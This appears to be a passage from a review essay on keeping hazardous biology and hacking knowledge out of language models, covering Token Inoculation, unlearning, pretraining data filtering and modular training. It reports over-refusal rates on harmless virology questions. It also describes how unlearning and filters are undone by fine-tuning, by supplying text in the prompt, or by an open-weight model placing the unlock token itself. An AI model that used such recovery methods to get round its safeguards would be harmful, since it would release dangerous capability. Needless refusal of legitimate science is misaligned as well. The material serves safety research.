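Lee and colleagues argue that developers should leave hazardous knowledge in the model but tie it to a signal that the developers control. Their method, Token Inoculation, adapts an earlier technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers train an unwanted behaviour under an explicit instruction. The model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent. Lee and colleagues replace the instruction with a new token that means nothing to the model at first.

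They give the token a meaning by continuing the model's pretraining on 5,000 biology documents from the collection released with WMDP, mixed with 10,000 general ones. Before each sentence that looks hazardous, they insert the token. To decide which sentences look hazardous, they collect 1,000 sentences with words typical of laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid", and 1,000 with words typical of clinical medicine, such as "patient". A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning. The hazard score of a new sentence s is

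score(s) = cos(e(s), mean(e for laboratory sentences) − mean(e for clinical sentences))

Sentences that score above 0.15 receive the token, which is 40.5% of those in the biology documents.

Next, they fine-tune the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the token directly before each correct answer. They also include 500 of the same questions without the token, each paired with a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities. The token is absent when the public uses the model, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

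For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the same refusals and ordinary examples but without the token or the hazardous answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions.

| | Original model | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP biology | 79.2% | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| Average accuracy on harmless subjects | 79.7% | 74.2% | 47.9% |
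| Harmless virology questions refused | 0 of 166 | 33 of 166 | 97 of 166 |

Plain refusal training suppressed more hazardous answers than Token Inoculation did, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless virology questions, compared with a fifth for the Token Inoculation model. The Token Inoculation model's low score on WMDP again reflects refusals rather than lost knowledge. In a version trained with chat formatting, accuracy was 10.1% without the token and 80.4% when the researchers supplied it.

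Both stages of training matter. Without the marking stage, accuracy on WMDP biology fell only to 36.9%. Marking too much of the text made the model refuse harmless biology as well.

### Scoring safety and usefulness together

Multiple-choice tests say little about what a model would write for a user, so Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had another language model grade the replies. They combined the results into one score. Safety S is the share of the original model's hazardous accuracy that training removed, and utility U is the share of its virology accuracy that remained. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

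F = 2SU / (S + U)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

| | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions answered correctly (originally 42.7%) | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Virology questions answered correctly (originally 34.3%) | 29.5% | 21.7% |
| Safety | 1 − 5.3/42.7 = 0.876 | 1 − 2.0/42.7 = 0.953 |
| Utility | 29.5/34.3 = 0.860 | 21.7/34.3 = 0.633 |
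| Combined score | 0.868 | 0.760 |

Token Inoculation's lead comes entirely from utility, which the score weights equally with safety. It answered about 49 of 166 virology questions correctly, compared with about 36 for plain refusal training, based on one training run of each method. Plain refusal training was safer. Lee and colleagues also had three language models check the replies to hazardous questions for practical detail that could help someone cause harm. At least one flagged 6.9% of Token Inoculation's replies and 3.5% of those from plain refusal training. A developer who cares more about preventing rare dangerous answers than about helping virologists might reasonably prefer plain refusal training.

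The combined score also treats a wrong answer the same as a refusal. RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge from a model, scored 0.759 while refusing only 0.4% of the hazardous questions. The model mostly gave wrong answers, and 13.8% of its replies contained dangerous practical detail.

Lee and colleagues therefore use a separate measure for precision, refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

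Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses harmless and hazardous questions at the same rate, and 1 for a model that refuses only hazardous ones. In the open-ended test, refusal rates with Token Inoculation were 30.1% on the harmless virology questions and 87.9% on the hazardous ones, for a selectivity of 0.66. With plain refusal training, the rates were 48.2% and 94.7%, for a selectivity of 0.49. Selectivity doesn't measure how many hazardous questions a model refuses, so a model that refused 10% of them and no harmless ones would still score 1.

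Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five models tested with multiple-choice questions, but the margin varied. On Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, it scored 0.794 and plain refusal training scored 0.761. This difference means little because the results of plain refusal training varied so much between runs.

### Why the refusals became more selective

Lee and colleagues used the activations just before the response to place questions on the line from benign to hazardous described earlier. After plain refusal training, the model was as likely to refuse a harmless question as a hazardous one at the same position. With Token Inoculation, it refused even the harmless questions nearest the hazardous end only about a third of the time. They infer that this model refuses according to the answer it would give, because it has learned both the answer and the refusal for the same question.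 Yuan and colleagues pursue a similar goal with safe completions.

The result may have a simpler explanation. The ordinary training examples covered conversation, common sense and grade-school science, but no virology, so plain refusal training included no harmless virology questions with answers. A developer who wanted precise refusals would surely include some. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, they added almost 3,000 harmless questions about computer security because they expected too many refusals otherwise. Token Inoculation still did better than the other methods at the levels of hazardous accuracy it reached, which suggests it offers something beyond extra examples. But the biology results would be more convincing if the training had included harmless virology questions too.

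To test whether knowledge itself makes refusal more selective, Lee and colleagues ran a randomised experiment. They took one model that had been through the marking stage and fine-tuned it 25 times, varying the share of hazardous questions that had a correct answer after the token. They used five levels between 30% and 100%, with five runs at each, and gave the remaining questions wrong answers. The refusals and ordinary examples were the same in every run. The researchers then supplied the token and measured each model's accuracy on WMDP biology to estimate how much hazardous knowledge it had retained.

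Refusals tended to be more selective in runs with higher accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.54 across 24 runs (p < 0.01). The researchers had excluded one run under a rule about refusal rates, which is questionable when refusal is the outcome, though one run probably had little effect on the result.

This result is weaker evidence about knowledge than the randomisation suggests. The researchers assigned the share of correct answers at random, but the correlation of 0.54 uses the accuracy they measured afterwards. Two runs with the same share can differ by luck, and a run that happened to train well might be both more accurate and more selective. In a variant with longer answers and 15 runs, the correlation was 0.68 with measured accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned share (p = 0.045). Randomisation protects only the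 second correlation from this confounding.

Even that figure could reflect the quality of the training signal rather than what the model knows. With four options, answers that are right 30% of the time are barely better than random letters. Training on them might damage the model's knowledge, or it might leave the knowledge intact and teach the model to answer badly after the token, in which case the accuracy measures willingness rather than capability. The noise might also make it harder to learn when to answer and when to refuse. Each of these could lower selectivity. A cleaner experiment would start with models that had learned different amounts of hazardous biology in pretraining, then fine-tune them all on the same correct answers. The existing experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model refuses more precisely when its training includes accurate examples of what it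 must refuse.

### What the method depends on

Token Inoculation works only if the provider controls the token. Lee and colleagues assume that users can send text to a company's servers but can't access the model directly. In their tests, typing the token into a question didn't help users, because the token works only at the start of the model's own reply. With an open-weight model, anyone could put it there, and most of the hazardous knowledge would come back. A company that vets its users could take advantage of this by supplying the token only for verified researchers, much as Marshall and colleagues propose for dual-use methods.

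The hazard score is also crude, because it measures how much a sentence sounds like laboratory work rather than how dangerous it is. In a sample passage about Epstein–Barr virus, the marked sentence lists the immune cells that control the infection, which is ordinary immunology. A company that wanted to classify hazards differently would have to mark the text again and retrain the model.

### Does toxic text make a model safer?

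Lee and colleagues' view draws on older research about toxic language, such as insults, threats and obscenity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. Removing toxic documents made the models' output less toxic but also made them worse at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that were best at identifying toxicity.

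In some cases, models lost little of their ability to recognize toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed books, a surprisingly toxic source, from the training data, the models' scores for identifying toxicity fell by 1.3% and their tendency to produce it fell by 6.2%. Books contain much besides toxic language, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing toxic language.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed an explanation. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They measured the overlap for concept i as

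E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves an average overlap of at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. In a toy model of this size, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity has a direction largely to itself, developers can suppress it with less damage to other abilities.

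They then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Probes detected toxicity slightly better in the version with the most 4chan text than in the clean one. The next table shows how toxic the models' writing was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
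|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but every treatment more effective. The gain was large for steering and preference optimisation but small for supervised fine-tuning. Beyond 10%, the benefit for steering began to shrink. Weak steering barely affected how well either model predicted ordinary text, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

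In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied refusal more directly, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusal. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. Pretraining only on the safest text raised that rate to 43.8%.

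Adding back rewritten sensitive material reduced compliance to 33.6%. One rewrite turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered compliance to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0%. The complete method also put a warning token in unsafe passages during pretraining, so the model could later steer away from text it associated with the token. Compliance then fell to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the token only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that marking text before fine-tuning matters.

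These figures measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how precisely it refuses. A separate test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful found no increase in over-refusal, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase.

### Knowing about a danger without knowing the details

A model needs to know that nerve agents kill people to recognise a request for one as harmful, but it is much less obvious that it needs to know how to make one. Maini and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because much of the improvement came from text that explained why something was harmful and left out the harmful content. The models that Orgad and colleagues damaged could still recognise harm, but they seem to have kept most of the underlying facts, so they don't show that a model can recognise harm without those facts.

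O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that exposure to bad material helps curb general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. They doubt that it helps with precise scientific facts, which come from a small number of documents that developers could filter out. They offer this as a hypothesis for why filtering worked better for biology than for toxicity. Their experiments do not test whether removing those facts makes refusals less precise, because they did not train the filtered models to follow instructions.

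In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested refusal in models that lacked knowledge of the subject they were trained to refuse. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and kept it out of the pretraining data for models with 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. A model pretrained on text with medical words replaced by a blank token refused about twice as many unseen health questions as a model that had learned medicine, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

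This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model must know what it refuses, but the result depended on how the researchers removed the knowledge. When they removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When they left medical words visible but did not train the model to predict them, it refused slightly fewer health questions than the model that knew medicine.

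Rathi and Radford suspect that the successful model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, and refused whatever was unfamiliar. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses the term "blind refusal" for when a model declines without showing that it understood the hazard. Blind refusal is good enough when the whole subject is off limits, but it's less useful for dual-use biology, where the model has to answer some virology questions and refuse others. Rathi and Radford found that probes on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, even though they separated medicine from everything else almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model.

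The filtered models could not draw fine distinctions because the researchers had removed the entire field. If developers removed only the hazardous part of virology, the hazardous questions might be the only virology questions unfamiliar to the model. The model could then refuse quite precisely without knowing the dangerous details, provided that the filter had correctly separated hazardous text from harmless text. Rathi and Radford did not test this, and Lee and colleagues experimented only on models that already had the hazardous knowledge.

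Concealed hazards are harder to detect for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. In Wintermute and colleagues' example, the request to produce a protein contains nothing alarming, and the model has to work out from the sequence in the attached file that the protein is toxic. It would need to recognise the sequence or have a tool that could, because knowing that toxins are dangerous would not be enough. Even knowledgeable models mostly fail at this. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether each task was safe, instead of carrying it out, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work.

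## Can dangerous knowledge be removed, or never learned?

Refusal leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, where anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it. Developers can instead use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the knowledge. They can also use pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns from it. A few newer methods let the model learn the material but confine it to parameters that the developer can delete.

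All of these methods can lower a model's score on hazardous questions towards the level of random guessing. They differ much more in how long the knowledge stays gone once someone trains the model further, so researchers judge them mainly by trying to restore it.

### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with the WMDP questions in 2024. It needs a trained model and two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. The researchers choose a layer, draw a random direction u in the space of activations, and fine-tune the model to minimise

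L = mean ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × mean ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary text

Here h_old is the original model's activation for a token at that layer, h_new is the changed model's activation, and c and α are constants. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one arbitrary point, c·u, so the later layers receive much the same meaningless input whatever the text is about. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

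In Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%. With the correction for guessing described earlier, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 67% to about 8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by only two percentage points overall. But it fell much further on MMLU's ordinary questions about virology and computer security, so the damage was less precise than the overall score suggests.

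The formula does not reward the model for losing a fact. RMU changes parameters in only three layers and leaves the later ones unchanged, so a small change that stops the scrambling might bring the knowledge back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability of RMU models, so the knowledge must have been there throughout.

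### How much comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger looked for surviving knowledge without teaching it to the model again. They used facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying an unlearning method to all of the facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the rest.

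After this fine-tuning, accuracy on the facts left out of it returned to 88% of its original level. A model that scored 70% before unlearning would be back at about 62%. If unlearning had erased the information, the fine-tuning would have taught the model little beyond the style of the questions.

Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more durable for facts they had recently taught the model by fine-tuning than for facts it had learned in pretraining. Experiments that plant artificial facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well a method works on hazardous knowledge, which comes from pretraining.

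### Making unlearning last

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later reported that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Circuit breaking, one of the sturdier methods, trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text become perpendicular to what they were before. *Deep Ignorance* reported that this protection quickly stopped working when a model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to.

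Bruce Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why unlearned abilities return in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took a model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a second model that had never had it. The second model was an ideal target for unlearning, but a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the ability back. Training changes parameters only as much as needed to change the output, which can leave most of the mechanism behind the old ability in place.

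When Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random parameters, on the outputs of an unlearned model, it acquired the unlearned model's behaviour without its hidden ability. Their method, UNDO, partly randomises the parameters of an unlearned model and then trains it to reproduce the outputs it gave before. More randomness makes the removal more durable, but the training then takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. That is still a lot of computation for a large model, and the comparison comes from small models and artificial tasks in language and arithmetic.

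In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) aim for a method that needs much less compute. They think unlearning fails because it mostly disturbs features that hazardous and ordinary text share, and later training easily repairs those features. Their method removes the shared features from each update, so the training changes only what is specific to the hazardous facts. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and then tried to recover the lost knowledge. The drop in accuracy that remained was at least 30 times as large as with circuit breaking, partly because circuit breaking lowered accuracy so little.

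### Leaving the text out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids leaving hidden knowledge in the model, provided that the filter catches enough. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this approach on hazardous biology. A language model first read the 24,453 biology papers released with WMDP and listed their key terms. A program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

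The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier, which cut 8.4% of the main pretraining data. For a third, they filtered less strictly by using the classifier in the last stage of training, which lowered the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Neither filtered model did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one on general tests, including school and college biology.

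Always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so the full question set was a poor measure of what the filtered models had failed to learn. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test on 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test they stayed somewhat above chance, and circuit breaking did slightly better. The filtered models' remaining advantage over chance may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

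The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. Scores rose but remained well below the unfiltered model's, whereas less than a tenth as much training had undone the effects of the unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not raise the filtered models' scores, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

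The figure of 10,000 steps is less impressive than it sounds, because it is only where the researchers stopped, and by a later estimate a run of that length costs about $50 in computing. They acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think getting good training material is the bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous information might be even harder to assemble. This obstacle doesn't exist where the material is already public.

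They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They used another language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors. The rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores, probably because text that only resembled biology still helped the models answer the questions. Training on documents that contain errors doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model a coherent set of false beliefs.

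### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that never learned dangerous information can still use it when the prompt supplies it. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text wherever that text comes from. Adding it to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to prompts containing example questions and answers, and to direct interference with its activations, but made little difference on most other tests. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

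In 2025 the researchers played this weakness down in a footnote. They reasoned that anyone who can supply a model with the dangerous text can read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it's much weaker for an agent that can search for papers, combine them and carry out a long piece of work, because the person then gets that work as well as the text.

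### Finer filters

Anthropic ran its own filtering experiment in 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe how they used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on what was left. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and general abilities held up. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33%, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

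(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

With the same correction, the unfiltered model scored only about 12% and the filtered one about 8%. Because the model learned little of this material even without filtering, the experiment is better evidence that filtering has few drawbacks than that it works well.

When only a sentence or two of a document is hazardous, removing the whole document also discards harmless text. In the experiments on medicine described in the previous section, Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to identify individual medical tokens. Filtering only those tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less loss of ability in other subjects.

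Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability. Extra computation improves predictions less and less, so a large difference in computation can correspond to a fairly modest difference in what a model gets right.

### Knowledge in removable parts

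Filtering also prevents legitimate uses of the knowledge. A company that wanted one model for the public and another for virologists would have to pay for two pretraining runs. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed instead controlling which parameters each piece of text can change during training. If only one part of the network learns from virology papers, the developer can later delete that part.

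Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*, focusing on labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. Their method doesn't prevent this, but much of what the model learns from such a document seems to end up in the part set aside for the subject. When some labels were wrong, the method removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to its other knowledge than filtering caused. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU.

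Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach to several subjects at once. Each layer of their models contains a large core network and a smaller module for each dual-use subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them. The core learns from about half of the batches, because some sharing helps the model make use of the module. On ordinary text the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.

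The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters in this way, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering would have, and one training run replaced five. Roland and colleagues found similar results in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The knowledge was harder to restore than after ordinary unlearning.

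But their attempts at recovery were mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what the filtered biology models were tested with in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that a determined attacker would recover part of the knowledge. Modules also suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes it. Before a public release, the developer would have to delete the hazardous modules, since anyone could switch them back on. The remaining model would resist recovery no better than a filtered model.

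### What it costs to undo a filter

The clearest evidence on that durability comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in missing letters, which teaches them a good deal about which mutations a protein can tolerate. They are usually open-weight, and filtering their training data has been the main safeguard. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, both left viral data out of training.

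Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, while narrower filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans or other complex organisms.

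The largest filtered model got worse at filling in viral proteins and at predicting the effects of their mutations, while its results on other proteins barely changed. The loss was concentrated in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one on which the unfiltered models performed best. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in filling in viral proteins. For mutations, they were the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss, and the family that includes influenza showed almost none. The average loss over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to the loss for a particular one.

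The researchers then gave the filtered models the viral proteins they had missed. The table shows how much computation it took for the most strictly filtered model to match an unfiltered model of the same size at filling in viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14 |
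| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Even the largest model needed no more than 1.4 billion tokens to recover, less than half a percent of its original training. Larger models needed more tokens than smaller ones, although Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer because they learn faster. They did learn faster, but they also had more to catch up on.

The rising cost may help protect much larger models, but probably not much. Between the two largest sizes, the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If it kept growing at that rate, undoing the filter in a model a thousand times larger would cost up to about $80,000. That might stop an individual, but not a government or a well-funded group. This estimate is also very rough, because it is based on two sizes of one kind of model.

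The price leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most of the sequences are public. The laboratory know-how discussed in *Deep Ignorance* is harder to find. Filtering should stay effective for longer when the missing material is scarce, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data as well as to the models.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has also become more pessimistic. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing data or put it in the prompt. He thinks his paper was too optimistic and says he underrated these attacks in 2025 because he was thinking of chatbots rather than agents. He thinks strict filtering might work for a while but will stop working as models improve. He wants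 developers to look for ways to stop an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it when a prompt supplies it, and he expects that to be hard.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has already filtered the training data of a model near the frontier and published a comparison. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. The company said it did not want its open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

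Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many the model could exploit within three attempts. The table combines these results with others from the same test, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

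| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training still added 48 percentage points over Kimi K3, and would have added 57 without the removal, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is much better at hacking than the one it replaced. The headline claim that Moonshot curbed its model's hacking ability is accurate only in comparison with a version that nobody outside the company can use.

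Moonshot kept to its own aim in one respect, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's, but outside tests are less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest network. Only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so AISI could not measure how much the filter reduced the model's abilities.

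The case is also a poor test of pretraining data filtering. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot did not filter K3's pretraining data, the new model would have inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The 81% would then reflect both old knowledge and new general skill, and the published scores would not show how much each contributed.

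### Would a capable model work it out anyway?

A more basic objection to filtering would apply even if the filter were perfect. People invented every existing weapon without being able to look up how to make it. A model that knew ordinary chemistry and biology, and reasoned well enough, might therefore work out what its developers had left out. It would use the same reasoning that makes it useful for legitimate science, so no filter could remove this ability without making the model less useful. A user might only need to describe what the weapon should do, without naming it.

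The argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Some hazardous knowledge follows from general principles. A good student could work out roughly what makes an infectious disease hard to control without having read about weapons. Other facts have to be found by experiment, such as which of several plausible changes to a virus has a certain effect. Reasoning can only narrow down the possibilities. The inventors of past weapons had laboratories, colleagues and years of failed attempts, and a model that only writes text has none of these unless its user supplies them.

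Hacking is different because the model can do the experiments itself. It can write an exploit, run it, see how it fails and try again within seconds. In Moonshot's test, the model also received the source code and a hint, which gave it most of what it needed to know about each flaw. This may be why removing security data made so little difference. General programming skill and quick feedback can replace much of what a hacker would otherwise learn from books.

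Results from small models seem at first to count against the argument. If larger models were better at filling in what a filter had removed, filtered models should catch up with unfiltered ones as both grow. Instead, the gap widened in Rathi and Radford's medical models, in the modular models that Roland and colleagues trained, and in the protein models. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the version trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting the effects of viral mutations. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, the models got worse mostly at those families, and training on the others didn't make up for the loss.

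Even as the gap widened, the filtered protein models still got better at viral mutations as they grew, just more slowly. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind its unfiltered version but is still far ahead of Kimi K3. Safety depends on how much a model can do, and a future filtered model could pass the level that makes an unfiltered one dangerous today.

In another of the protein experiments, a filtered model regained much of its lost ability without any of the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, which its filter allowed. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which kept its lead.

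None of these small models could reason at length, which is how a capable model would probably reconstruct missing knowledge. A better test would train two large reasoning models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and question them without internet access. Experts would first sort the questions into those whose answers follow from textbook science and those that depend on particular observations. If the argument is right, the filtered model should do better on the textbook questions the longer it reasons, and larger filtered models should close more of the gap with their unfiltered counterparts. Extra reasoning should help much less on questions that depend on observations.

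A filtered model might reproduce an answer from a paper that the filter missed, which would complicate the result. The researchers could check for this by training more models with stricter filters. An ability that came from leaked documents should shrink as the filter tightens, while one that the model inferred from other material should mostly remain. They could run the experiment on a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and publish the answers along with the questions.

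## How can testers tell a model that cannot from one that will not?

Testers usually estimate how dangerous a model is by asking it questions and marking its answers, but a refusal gives them no answer to mark. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 four-option questions about hazardous biology. The model refuses 600 and gets 320 of the other 400 right. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and looks as if it knows almost nothing about the subject. If the tester leaves refusals out, the model scores 80% and looks like an expert.

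Neither figure shows how much the model knows. The 80% would be right only if the model knew the refused questions as well as the others, but it may well have refused the most specialised ones, which are probably harder. If it knew none of the 600 and guessed, it would get about 150 right and score 47% overall, compared with 92% if it knew them all. That range is too wide to support a decision about releasing the model, and the tester can narrow it only by getting the model to answer.

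*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher asked several models a question about removing human DNA from clinical samples. A molecular biologist graded Claude Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best open-weight answers at 85%. The newer Opus 5.5 got no grade because its safeguards blocked the question, which is little evidence that it knows less biology than Opus 5.

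### Getting the model to answer

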